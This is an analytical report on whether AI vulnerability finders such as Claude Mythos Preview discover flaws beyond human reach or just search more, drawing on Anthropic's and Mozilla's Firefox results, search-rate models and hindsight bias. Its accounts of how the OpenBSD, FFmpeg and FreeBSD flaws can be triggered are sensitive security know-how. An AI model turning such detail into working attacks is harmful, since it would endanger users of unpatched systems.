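# Does AI find software vulnerabilities that humans could not, or the same ones faster?

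## The question and the terms it needs

Vulnerability discovery is the search for mistakes in software that an attacker could use, for instance to crash a machine or take control of it. For decades people did this by reading code and running automated testing tools. People began using language models for it around 2024, and by 2026 AI systems were reporting thousands of previously unknown mistakes, many in programs that experts had audited for years. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), reports that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. It is disputed whether this surge means that AI is finding mistakes human experts could not have found, or that it is putting far more work into finding mistakes they could have found too.

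Two organisations that worked with the same model reached different conclusions. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it released only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a 16-year-old mistake that the model had found in FFmpeg, a widely used library for decoding video. The paper reported that every automated tester and human reviewer had missed the mistake, and took this as a sign of a "qualitative difference" that advanced language models provide. Two weeks later *The zero-days are numbered*, published by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that the Firefox team had fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had found and had seen none that an elite human researcher could not have found. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox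 Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) identifies the writer of Mozilla's account as Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer.

Anthropic's and Mozilla's statements can both be true of the same vulnerability, because Anthropic's is about what people did not find and Mozilla's is about what a person could have found. Whether a person "could" have found it depends on how much searching is allowed, so we have to specify that before going further.

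### Finders and their tools

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that an attacker could use. Many bugs are not flaws in this sense, because they only annoy the user. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so they have had no chance to repair it.

Before language models, the two main ways to look for zero-days in well-maintained software were fuzzing and expert code review. A fuzzer automatically feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, such as millions of slightly broken video files, and watches for crashes. It is cheap to run and can run continuously, but it finds only the flaws its inputs happen to trigger. Mozilla notes that some parts of a program are harder to fuzz than others, which leaves coverage uneven. In expert code review, a specialist reads the source code, works out what the programmer assumed, and looks for an input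 that breaks the assumption. Elite researchers find flaws this way that fuzzers miss, but the work is slow and few people can do it.

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text and code. It can read source code and write commands for a computer to run. To look for flaws, it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model code, tools and instructions and checks its findings. In Anthropic's simple harness, Carlini and colleagues put the target program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that was, in essence, a request to find a vulnerability. The model then read the code, guessed at possible flaws, ran the program to test its guesses, and either reported a bug with a demonstration or said it had found nothing. Each such attempt is called a run. The harness assigned each run a different file, starting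 with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. In a last step, the model judged whether each bug report was real and interesting.

Checking matters because refuting a wrong report takes much more effort than producing one. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), open-source projects knew AI bug reports mostly as unwanted slop only months earlier. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) attribute the relevant capability to the whole pipeline, including its tools and feedback, rather than to the model's own judgement that a bug exists. In this report, "AI" means a model in a harness, so a better harness can increase the number of vulnerabilities AI finds with no change to the model.

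Effort is the work spent searching, measured in expert time, runs, computation or money, and it is easy to undercount. Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but they note that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run to pay for. The cost of a find should therefore include the runs that found nothing, as well as the cost of checking. Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of generating and validating reports by the number that turn out to be genuine.

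### A model of search

Suppose that each unit of effort gives a finder the same small chance of hitting a particular flaw. The chance of missing it then shrinks by the same proportion with every further unit. Write r_ic for the detection rate, the chance per unit of effort that a finder of type c finds flaw i. The chance that the finder has found the flaw after effort E is

1 − exp(−r_ic E)

and the average effort up to the find is 1/r_ic. A flaw with a human rate of 0.1 per expert-year costs human experts ten expert-years on average.

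Brady, Anderson and Ball used this formula for software testing in the 1990s, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, with a separate rate for every bug. Rescorla's exponential model, one of several listed in *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2012), has the same form but uses a single rate for all flaws, which is too simple here. The second subscript, for the type of finder, has a precedent in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000), by Littlewood, Popov and colleagues. They gave each method its own chance of missing each fault, so a fault that is hard for one method to find may be easy for another.

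Rates differ enormously between flaws. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Those are rates of failure in use, and an expert who reads the code may do much better than chance use does. Still, they make it plausible that a mature program holds some flaws that cost ten expert-years to find and others that cost a thousand. Take one of each and call them the easy flaw and the hard flaw:

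| Expert-years spent | Chance of finding the easy flaw (10 years on average) | Chance of finding the hard flaw (1,000 years on average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 63% | 1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Ten human experts working for a year almost certainly would not have found the hard flaw, but a thousand probably would have. Enough effort will find any flaw that experts find at a rate above zero, so "could not be found" has no meaning without a stated budget of effort. The reach of a kind of finder is the set of flaws it could find within that budget. If "could" means at least an even chance, the easy flaw comes within human reach at about 7 expert-years and the hard one at about 690.

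Holley's sentence doesn't specify a budget, though the same post mentions attackers who spend many months of human effort on a single bug. Being able to find flaws of a certain kind also doesn't mean being able to find a particular one, though the two are easy to confuse. If a program had 200 flaws as hard to find as the hard one, a hundred expert-years of review would turn up about 19 of them. An expert who then saw one of the other 181 would recognise the type and correctly say that people find such flaws, but a second hundred expert-years of review would probably still miss that particular one.

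### Broad search and deep insight

Broad search means applying more effort to find more of the flaws that humans could already find. In the model, this can be either a larger E or a set of AI rates that are all the same multiple of the human rates, since multiplying every rate by 100 has the same effect on the formula as multiplying the effort by 100. Such a system does the work of a very large team of human experts for less money.

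Deep insight means finding flaws that human experts would not have found with any realistic effort. In this case, AI finds some flaws at a rate well above the human rate, which is near zero.

Finding many vulnerabilities with AI does not show whether humans could have found them, because more testing alone can also turn up many. According to Brady and colleagues, the number of bugs left in well-tested software falls with the logarithm of the number of tests, so each tenfold increase in testing removes roughly the same number of bugs. They derived this for random testing, and it may not carry over exactly to experts or AI. If something similar holds, though, a hundredfold increase in effort would find about twice that number in code that looked nearly clean, without any new insight.

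A single spectacular find also can't show whether an AI's advantage is uniform or lopsided. For the same money, one AI system might find both the easy flaw and the hard one at 100 times the human rate, while another matches experts on the easy flaw and is 100 times faster on the hard one. With a budget that would pay for ten expert-years, each system has a 63% chance of finding the hard flaw, against 1% for human experts, so that find alone doesn't distinguish the two systems. But the first is practically certain to find the easy flaw, while the second has a 37% chance of missing it. An evaluator therefore has to compare rates over many flaws, including those the AI missed.

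The example also shows that the two hypotheses are ends of a scale, which describes how the ratio of the AI rate to the human rate varies from flaw to flaw. At one end the ratio is the same for every flaw, and at the other it is ordinary for most flaws but enormous for a few that people almost never find. Even a uniform ratio can be so large, and the runs so cheap, that the system finds flaws no human budget would have paid for. The practical result is then hard to distinguish from deep insight, even though the system is only searching more. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) offers another way to define the scale, by modelling discovery with an initial rate and an exponent for how much harder each further flaw is to find than the last. A system that improves only the initial rate is doing broad search, while one that improves the exponent moves towards the other end because its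 rate of discovery falls more slowly.

The formula does not account for experts learning as they read, or for newly published techniques, which can quickly raise the rate at which humans find a whole class of flaws. It also ignores the fact that runs of the same AI model are not fully independent, since they may miss the same flaws. The formula helps keep the claims distinct, but it is too simple to fit data exactly.

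### Unfound, unsearched and unfindable

Saying that nobody found a vulnerability is different from saying that nobody looked for it or that nobody could have found it. The first claim is about the past, and it is usually the only one anyone can check. The second is about effort, and the third is about rates of discovery and budgets. Arguments about AI and zero-days often start from the fact that nobody found a vulnerability and conclude that nobody could have.

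Expert review finds bugs only in the code it covers. A browser may have had hundreds of expert-years of review while one of its files had only an afternoon. Brady and colleagues note that testers concentrate on a program's expected use or on what they know best, that bugs outside this focus survive, and that a new tester often finds important ones quite quickly. The new tester need not be cleverer to do this. A harness that assigns one run to each file is well suited to finding bugs that earlier reviewers overlooked. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026), a journalist with no coding experience used two free AI models to find, in six hours, a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 websites use. This is striking evidence of how little time, money and expertise a search can now take, but it would be evidence about the limits of human experts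 only if experts had first spent serious time on that plugin.

It also matters whether a person or a fuzzer did the searching. The FFmpeg flaw needs a video frame cut into 65,536 slices, when real video uses a handful per frame, so a fuzzer could run the faulty code for years and almost never produce the input that breaks it. A person reading the same lines may have a far higher chance per hour of finding the flaw. Years of fuzzing are therefore weak evidence about whether a human reviewer could have found it. Better evidence would be the number of hours reviewers spent on that part of the decoder, since sixteen years could include many such hours or hardly any.

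When people have actually searched for a flaw and missed it, the flaw is more likely to be one that is hard for them to find. Suppose a flaw is equally likely to be easy or hard to find. If nobody has looked, its survival doesn't change those odds. After 30 expert-years of fruitless review of the right code, the odds are about 19 to 1 that it is hard to find, because an easy flaw would have had only a 5% chance of lasting that long. Littlewood and colleagues argue more generally that when a method has failed to find a fault once, the fault is probably difficult for that method, and a second application is likely to fail too.

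But failing to find a flaw puts only a loose limit on the rate at which humans could find it. As a rule of thumb, E expert-years without a find rule out, with 95% confidence, rates above 3/E per expert-year. Fifty expert-years without a find therefore show that a flaw takes more than about 17 expert-years to find on average, which is far from showing that people can't find it. Showing that it takes at least 1,000 would require 3,000 expert-years without a find. No one will run that experiment, so the claim that humans could not have found a flaw needs evidence beyond their failure to find it.

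The available evidence is indirect. Experts can read a flaw that an AI system found and judge how hard it would have been for a person to find. Experimenters can give people and AI systems the same target and the same budget. Statisticians can use the overlap between separate searches to estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Records of two finders reporting the same flaw, from before and after AI tools spread, provide some evidence of how similar the finders' rates are. The ages of the flaws are easy to measure but, for the reasons just given, hard to interpret.

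## What experts see in individual flaws

An expert who reads a flaw that an AI system found can say what kind of mistake it is, how many separate facts the finder had to combine, and whether finding it took an idea new to the field. Like a medical case report on a single patient, such an account can establish that something happens but not how often, and it has no comparison group. A claim that no human would have found the flaw, or that any good researcher would have, is only the writer's judgement. Much of the public argument about AI and zero-days rests on a few of these accounts.

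### The OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws

The OpenBSD flaw was for 27 years in the code for TCP, a protocol that numbers the bytes two computers exchange so the sender can tell what has arrived. In 1998 OpenBSD adopted an extension that lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges, such as bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The sender keeps a list of the gaps, here bytes 11 to 14. Each new acknowledgement can shrink or delete gaps, and can also add a new one at the end of the list.

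Carlini and colleagues trace the crash to three features of this code, each harmless alone. First, the code checks where an acknowledged range ends but not where it starts. Normally this doesn't matter, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10. Second, the code fails if a single acknowledgement deletes the only gap on the list and adds another, because it then tries to attach the new gap to an entry it has just deleted. This would normally be impossible, because the range would have to start both before the gap and after every byte acknowledged so far. Third, the byte numbers have only 32 bits and wrap around to zero, and the code compares two of them by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign. If the numbers are very far apart, the subtraction overflows and gives the wrong sign. Because the start isn't checked, a hostile sender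 can pick one so far away that the code treats both conditions as true, and the machine crashes.

To find this flaw, a reviewer has to notice a missing check that is harmless by itself, notice a dangerous branch that the surrounding logic seems to rule out, and then ask whether the arithmetic really rules it out. Integer overflow is a standard topic in security courses, and a competent programmer can follow the explanation in a few minutes. But each piece looks fine by itself, so a reviewer who approves them one at a time has no reason to look at them again. Random inputs miss the flaw because a fuzzer would need an open connection with exactly one gap on the list, and then a number from a narrow range among about four billion. Almost every other number would have no noticeable effect.

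The FFmpeg flaw takes fewer steps to understand. FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format, divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. Table entries can go up to 65,535, and the programmers used that number to mean "no slice here yet". The counter that numbers the slices can go higher, so if a frame has enough slices, one of them gets the number 65,535. The decoder then treats empty space next to that slice as part of it and writes outside its own memory.

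A fuzzer almost never produces such a frame. A reviewer would have to ask how large a number the table can hold and whether that number already has an assigned meaning. The mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when someone reorganised the code. Before then, a reviewer could have seen the mistake and reasonably let it pass.

Carlini and colleagues chose the FFmpeg flaw to illustrate their "qualitative difference", although they don't consider it critical and expect that an attacker would struggle to use it. Their post also describes a more serious but simpler flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. For 17 years, its file-sharing service let anyone on the internet take complete control of an affected server, because the code copied up to 400 bytes from an incoming message into a space with room for 96. Carlini and colleagues credit this find to scale, because a model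 can search even the files that people skip, assuming that "obviously someone would have checked that before."

By Anthropic's own account, the most dangerous of the three finds came from broad search. The OpenBSD and FFmpeg finds are more likely to have taken deep insight, but neither needed an idea that experts lacked. Carlini and colleagues write in their conclusion that there are only so many classes of vulnerability, and that the model's finds are of a kind "previously only achievable by expert professionals". That is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of "qualitative difference". The weaker reading, that the model is better than fuzzers because it can reason about code, fits all three cases.

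### The Firefox results

Firefox offers many more cases, judged by the people who maintain its code. The first large scan used Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier, publicly released Anthropic model. Anthropic picked Firefox because it is one of the best-tested open-source programs. The model first reproduced a high percentage of a set of old Firefox flaws, but those might have been in its training data, so the team asked it to find new ones. It reported a real flaw after twenty minutes. Within two weeks it had found 22 vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bug reports in all.

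Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* also describes the other 90 bugs. Some of the less serious ones overlapped with what fuzzers usually find, but the model also found types of logic error that fuzzers had not uncovered. Mozilla fixed the 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox 148.

Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed the 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. A moderate flaw would be rated high if it didn't require the victim to do something unusual and complicated, and a low one is a nuisance, such as a safe crash. Mozilla rates flaws by their symptoms and generally doesn't build an attack to check whether it would work. A high rating also doesn't mean that a flaw is enough on its own to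 take over a computer, because attackers usually have to combine several to get through the browser's layers of defence.

Mozilla normally keeps detailed reports private for months, but it opened twelve early. They vary a lot in the kind of thinking they needed:

- A 15-year-old flaw in the code for an HTML element called `<legend>` appears only when rare conditions in distant parts of the browser coincide, including a limit on nested function calls and the timing of memory clean-up.
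- A flaw in the layout of tables resembles the FFmpeg one. A table with more than 65,535 rows can overflow a 16-bit field, and fuzzers had missed this for years although the test case is extremely small.
- An error in the compiler that speeds up web programs was in code that Mozilla's staff and outside researchers had fuzzed extensively.
- One flaw let a web page's process hand an image to a more privileged part of the browser for decoding. Nothing crashes here. A finder has to see that the privileged part shouldn't trust the image.

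Several of the twelve flaws are sandbox escapes. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with few rights, and an escape lets an attacker move from there into the privileged process that controls the browser. Mozilla says fuzzers are notoriously bad at finding these, and that AI covers this part of the browser much more thoroughly. Of the twelve, the `<legend>` flaw is probably the most likely to have required deep insight, because no single piece of code looks wrong enough to attract attention. An expert could guess the table flaw by asking what happens when a counter reaches 65,535.

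Mozilla also reported the model's failed attempts, which vendors rarely publish. Human researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla then froze the prototypes in the privileged process so that they could not be changed. The harness logs show that the model tried this route many times and failed each time. So at least part of its search repeated an approach people had already used. This is mild evidence for broad search, although a finder with deep insight would presumably try the known routes too.

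### Why 22 became 271

It is tempting to read the jump from 22 to 271 as the difference between two models. But several other things changed as well:

| | Scan behind Firefox 148 | Scan behind Firefox 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Early Claude Mythos Preview |
| Who ran it | Anthropic's researchers | Mozilla |
| Harness | Anthropic's | Mozilla's own, built on its fuzzing systems |
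| Where it searched | JavaScript engine first, nearly 6,000 C++ files in all | Files and functions chosen by staff and automated signals |
| Vulnerabilities | 22 | 271 |
| Rated high | 14 | 180 |

High-severity flaws rose about as steeply as the total, so looser counting of minor bugs doesn't explain the increase. Some of it may be explained by the harness Mozilla built after the first scan, which ran many searches in parallel, removed duplicates and passed the results to the engineers responsible. Mozilla used the engineers' feedback to improve the prompts. Early trials of the harness still used Opus 4.6, and Mozilla says even these turned up "an impressive amount of previously-unknown vulnerabilities" that took complex reasoning to find. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

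Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271, outsiders had reported 41, and Mozilla had found another 111 itself. Roughly a third of those 111 came from Mythos Preview, a third from other models in the same harness, and a third from fuzzing and other older techniques. The older techniques therefore accounted for about 37 fixes, more than Mozilla's typical monthly total in 2025. Some of these fixes may have been waiting for a release, but it looks as though people were also working harder on security. They have kept this up. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that security fixes took 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort by November, up from about 10% a year earlier.

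Another difference between the scans made the new model's task harder. By the time Mythos Preview searched Firefox, Opus 4.6 had already found many of the flaws that were easiest for a language model to find, and Mozilla had fixed at least the first 22. Mythos Preview still found 271 more. Because of the differences between the scans, the real gap between the models could be smaller or larger than the raw numbers suggest.

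Readers argued about this in the comments on *Firefox* (2026), a notice of Mozilla's post on the Linux news site LWN. aphedges objected that there was no baseline because Mozilla hadn't run Opus 4.6 in the same setup. malmedal answered that the 22 earlier flaws were the baseline, and that Mozilla was improving a browser, not writing an academic paper. Both have a point, but only a comparison under the same conditions can show how much the model contributed. In another online discussion, JeremyNT and IainIreland considered whether Opus with better prompts could have found the same bugs. IainIreland, who had seen the bugs but had no direct access to Mythos Preview, thought it might be possible but asked where those bugs were, in that case. Mozilla's early trials partly answer that question, since Opus 4.6 did find serious flaws once it had a better harness.

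A comparison with people is also missing. A reader of *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) wondered whether an ordinary code audit would have found a similar number. Nobody knows, because nobody has paid for one on that scale.

### Mozilla's argument that the defects are finite

Mozilla doubts that future models will discover forms of vulnerability that people can't comprehend. Programmers divide software like Firefox into modules so that people can reason about whether it works correctly, which leaves it complex "but not arbitrarily complex". Mozilla also says that the number of defects is finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all.

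The argument is persuasive about whether people can understand these flaws, since every flaw in the published reports makes sense to an engineer once someone explains it. But as a commenter called cypherpunks2 pointed out on LWN, people may be able to understand a bug that they could never have found.

Even when every component of a program is easy to understand, a flaw in how they interact can be hard to find. If a program has 1,000 components and a flaw appears only when three particular ones interact, there are about 166 million possible sets of three. An expert checking one set per minute would need nearly 1,400 working years to check them all. Real experts can dismiss most combinations at a glance, so the true figure would be far lower. But modular design mostly makes the individual modules easy to understand, and flaws like the `<legend>` one come from interactions between distant parts.

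Another LWN commenter, rgmoore, argued Mozilla's side in terms of what a talented human could find "given infinite patience". cypherpunks2 replied that, with infinite patience, that person could write a mathematical proof that the whole program meets its specification, which is wildly impractical for anything as large as a browser. The exchange shows that Mozilla's claim means little without a limit on how much effort the human can spend.

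Mozilla qualified its argument in a footnote. If AI writes more of the code, it said, programs may become too complex for people to understand, and the complexity of bugs could then grow at least as fast as the ability to find them. Mozilla considers it essential that people can understand the code of browsers and operating systems. Its argument therefore applies to software as people have built it so far, and would be weaker for a program that no human had designed or read.

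The hope of finding every defect has met several objections. The number of defects could be finite and still very large. Schneier agreed that the technology favours defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly, but a commenter on that post replied that people find more bugs every time they look harder. Stiennon, in *We Are Doing This*, welcomed Mozilla's approach but noted that fixing everything a model finds doesn't justify calling the code perfect.

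Later results so far support the objectors. In November 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in security. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model had found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and had shown that 30 known flaws were worse than people thought. Some of the 81 may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April, but probably not all of them are. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) counts 167 security fixes in a single release in October. Trends in such counts are hard to interpret because Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory bug its staff find, instead of grouping them as it used to (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026).

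The new finds also cast some doubt on another claim in Mozilla's April post, that the team had found no category or complexity of flaw that humans could find and Mythos Preview couldn't. The claim may be true of categories, but a list of the model's successes can't establish that, because the relevant evidence is the flaws that people found and the model missed.

### Judging with the answer in view

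The engineers already knew where each flaw was when they concluded that an elite researcher could have found all 271. A good bug report identifies the faulty code, explains what goes wrong and includes a small input that triggers the flaw. This removes nearly all of the searching, and the remaining work takes minutes.

Psychologists call this error hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had people read about historical events and estimate how likely various outcomes were. Those who had learned the outcome rated it as more likely than those who hadn't, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had affected their answers. Expertise doesn't remove the bias. In *Hindsight Bias Among Physicians Weighing the Likelihood of Diagnoses* (1981), Arkes, Wortmann and colleagues gave doctors a case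 history and asked what probability they would have assigned to each possible diagnosis. Doctors who had been told that one of the least likely diagnoses was correct gave it a much higher probability than doctors who hadn't been told the answer.

Neither experiment involved source code, but Mozilla's engineers faced a similar question: whether they would have seen a flaw if nobody had told them about it. Hindsight should make them more likely to say yes, so Mozilla's judgement probably overestimates what human researchers could have found, though nobody has measured by how much.

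Anthropic's choice of cases skews the picture in the other direction. Carlini and colleagues describe the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws as two of three "particularly interesting" bugs, chosen from thousands, so they are closer to the most impressive examples available than to typical ones. But over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so the company couldn't discuss them. The ones it could discuss may be simpler than average if maintainers fix simple flaws first. For some of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic fingerprint of its report, which will later prove that it had the report at the time. This guards against inventing or rewriting cases afterwards, but not against selecting unrepresentative ones.

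Mozilla's statement about all 271 flaws avoids this problem, but its twelve public reports don't. The team tried to cover different parts of the browser and called its selection "somewhat arbitrary". The sample is also small. If 14 of the 271 flaws, about 5%, were beyond any realistic human effort, a random dozen would include none of them slightly more than half the time. An outsider who reads the twelve and finds nothing superhuman has therefore learned little about the other 259.

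Figures for large groups of flaws avoid the bias of hand-picked cases, but they usually measure something other than difficulty. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports a Google analysis in which flaws found by AI were more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely. Such severity matters to defenders, but it doesn't make a flaw harder to find. The FreeBSD flaw was simple even though it allowed complete remote control, while the FFmpeg flaw was obscure and nearly useless to an attacker.

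### What a blind rating study would look like

The raters in these accounts also knew who had found each flaw. Someone who expects AI to be superhuman may see genius in an ordinary overflow that a sceptic might attribute only to patience. Both companies had reasons to prefer a particular story, because Anthropic was presenting a new model and Mozilla was reassuring people that defenders can win.

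A blind study could remove this influence. Researchers would take a random sample of confirmed flaws that AI systems, human experts and fuzzers had found in the same programs. An editor would rewrite all the reports in one format and remove names, dates and anything else that reveals the finder. Experts who had never seen the flaws would then estimate how many hours a skilled reviewer would need to find each one, given only the program and a general instruction to look for vulnerabilities. They would also guess who had found each flaw, to check whether the blinding had worked. If AI has deep insight, some of its finds should get estimates far above almost anything that people found. If it only searches more, the estimates for AI and human finds should largely overlap.

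Such a study would need to sample about 59 AI finds to have a 95% chance of including at least one flaw of a type that makes up 5% of them. It would also need to account for hindsight, because blinded experts don't know who found a flaw but still see what the flaw is. The study could include flaws for which someone recorded how long the search took, and use them to correct the experts' estimates. It could also give some experts the relevant files without the report and let them search for a day before they give a rating.

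Neither Anthropic nor Mozilla describes a study like this. The closest thing in their accounts is a severity check, in which Anthropic's outside contractors judged how much harm each flaw could do but weren't asked how hard it would have been to find. They reviewed 198 of the model's reports, matching its severity rating exactly in 89% of cases and coming within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues don't mention hiding the model's rating from the contractors, so it may have influenced theirs. ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), from the non-profit group behind the web-security service Let's Encrypt, says that wrong severity ratings are still common in AI reports generally. The difference could come from better models and harnesses, or from contractors' ratings that weren't independent.

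Even a well-run blind study would have to choose carefully which human-found flaws to include. People have searched Firefox and OpenBSD for decades, so flaws found there now tend to be harder to find than those found ten years ago, even if the finder has no special insight. A fair study would compare the AI's flaws with ones that human experts found in the same code during the same months, such as any of the 41 that outsiders reported to Mozilla in April and found without AI.

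## Experiments that compare finders at equal effort

Expert assessments of individual flaws don't measure how often a finder fails. An experiment can measure this by giving two finders the same target and budget and counting the flaws each one misses. Most of the experiments below compare AI systems with each other, because running them costs less than hiring experts. If a new system only searches more, an older one should find the same flaws given enough runs. If the new system can find flaws that the older one can't, the older one should eventually stop finding more, even with additional runs, while some flaws are still found only by the new system.

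An older model is an imperfect stand-in for human experts, because the older and newer models might both find flaws that people never would, or miss some that people would notice. Still, if a cheap older model can find a flaw, it's hard to argue that finding it took a new kind of ability.

### How success grows with the number of runs

Write p for the chance that a single run finds a particular flaw. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs finds it is

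1 − (1 − p)^k

which is the earlier formula with effort counted in whole runs. With p = 0.001 a single run nearly always fails, but 1,000 runs have a 63% chance of finding the flaw and 3,000 runs have a 95% chance. A model that needs a thousand tries can therefore reach the same flaw as one that finds it every time, at about a thousand times the number of runs.

An average success rate over many flaws doesn't show what more runs would achieve. Suppose two systems each find half of a set of flaws when they get one run per flaw. System A has a 50% chance of finding each flaw. System B always finds the same half and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding each of the rest.

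| Runs per flaw | Share System A finds | Share System B finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 55% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 82% |

After ten runs, System B has found half the flaws and seems to have hit its limit, but by 10,000 runs it has found most of the rest. A flat stretch in the curve means that p for the remaining flaws is small compared with one over the number of runs so far, but not necessarily zero.

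*Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of known flaws in the Linux kernel, contains a real curve that flattens like this. The AI system it tested reproduced 56 of 100 flaws in one round of runs and 52 in the next. If every flaw had had the same chance, the two rounds together would have covered about 79 of them, but they covered only 63. A third round on the 37 failures added one more, and further repeats added none. So although the system averaged 54% in the first two rounds, it had little or no chance of reproducing 36 of the flaws. Learning whether that chance is 1% or 0.001% would take hundreds or thousands of further runs per flaw. People had also already found all of these flaws, and the results may be different for discovering new ones.

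Making each run longer is another way to increase effort, but it may help less than adding more runs. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), models working on two collections of hacking exercises stopped benefiting from longer runs before they had used a million tokens (words or pieces of words). But they solved some exercises in one attempt and failed them in another, so a fresh attempt could still help.

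### Fuzzing as the reference curve

Knowing what results pure search produces helps to recognise a system that only searches more. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, worked this out from more than four years of processor time spent on almost 300 open-source programs. They recorded when each fuzzer made its discoveries and rescaled the times to calculate what more machines would have discovered, assuming that they shared everything without delay.

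Adding machines made finding the same flaws much faster. In a set of 25 programs that each contained a known flaw, 512 machines would expose in under a minute what one machine exposed in 5 hours and 40 minutes. Finding additional flaws was harder, because each one required multiplying the number of machines by a roughly constant factor. In a hypothetical example, Google stops finding flaws with 25,000 machines, switches to 100 times as many for a month, and finds five more. An attacker who then used 100 times as many machines as that could expect to find at most another five.

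The explanation lies in how much p varies between flaws. Adding the formula over all flaws gives the expected number of finds after n inputs:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

where p_i is the chance that one input triggers flaw i. Each flaw goes from almost certainly missed to almost certainly found when n is around 1/p_i. If about as many flaws have a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and so on down, every tenfold increase in effort collects one more such band. On a chart with effort on a logarithmic scale, the total rises in a straight line. Böhme and Falk note that the law fails if all flaws are equally likely or if only one is left. Brady and colleagues had derived a similar logarithmic law for random testing in the 1990s.

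Finds from pure search also level off on an ordinary chart, so an older model whose finds tail off may just be following this curve. It is more useful to measure how many times more effort the older model needs to find the same flaws as the new one. If the multiple is similar for easy and hard flaws, that suggests broad search, whereas a far larger multiple for hard flaws suggests deep insight. Böhme and Falk also recommend comparing fuzzers by the time they take to find the same bugs, because a small lead in the number found can hide a huge lead in efficiency.

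Their results cover fuzzers, which generate inputs largely at random, whereas a language model can choose where to look. One practitioner they quote, Cornelius Aschermann, objected that the difficulty of a bug isn't fixed, since a fuzzer given the grammar of its inputs can find the bug with orders of magnitude less effort. A better method can therefore raise p enormously for some flaws and hardly at all for others. This can be true of a better fuzzer too, so a tool that far outperforms one earlier tool on only some flaws doesn't necessarily have an advantage over people.

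### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's thousand or so runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen findings besides the serious TCP flaw. The harness assigned runs to different files, so most of them never had a fair chance at that flaw, and we can't infer that p was about 0.001 for it. If a single run got the right file and succeeded, p for runs on that file could be close to 1. The several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which cost about $10,000, leave the same uncertainty. We would need repeated runs on the same file to learn how hard each flaw was for the model.

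Carlini and colleagues report one comparison between models with equal numbers of runs. Anthropic regularly tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data. Anthropic then grades the worst crash the model can cause on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to full control over what the program does next.

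| Worst crash | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful more |
| Tier 5 (full control) | 0 | 10 |

The first figure for Opus 4.6 is the sum of 150 to 175 crashes at tier 1 and about 100 at tier 2, assuming the two counts don't overlap. Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, had about the same results as Opus.

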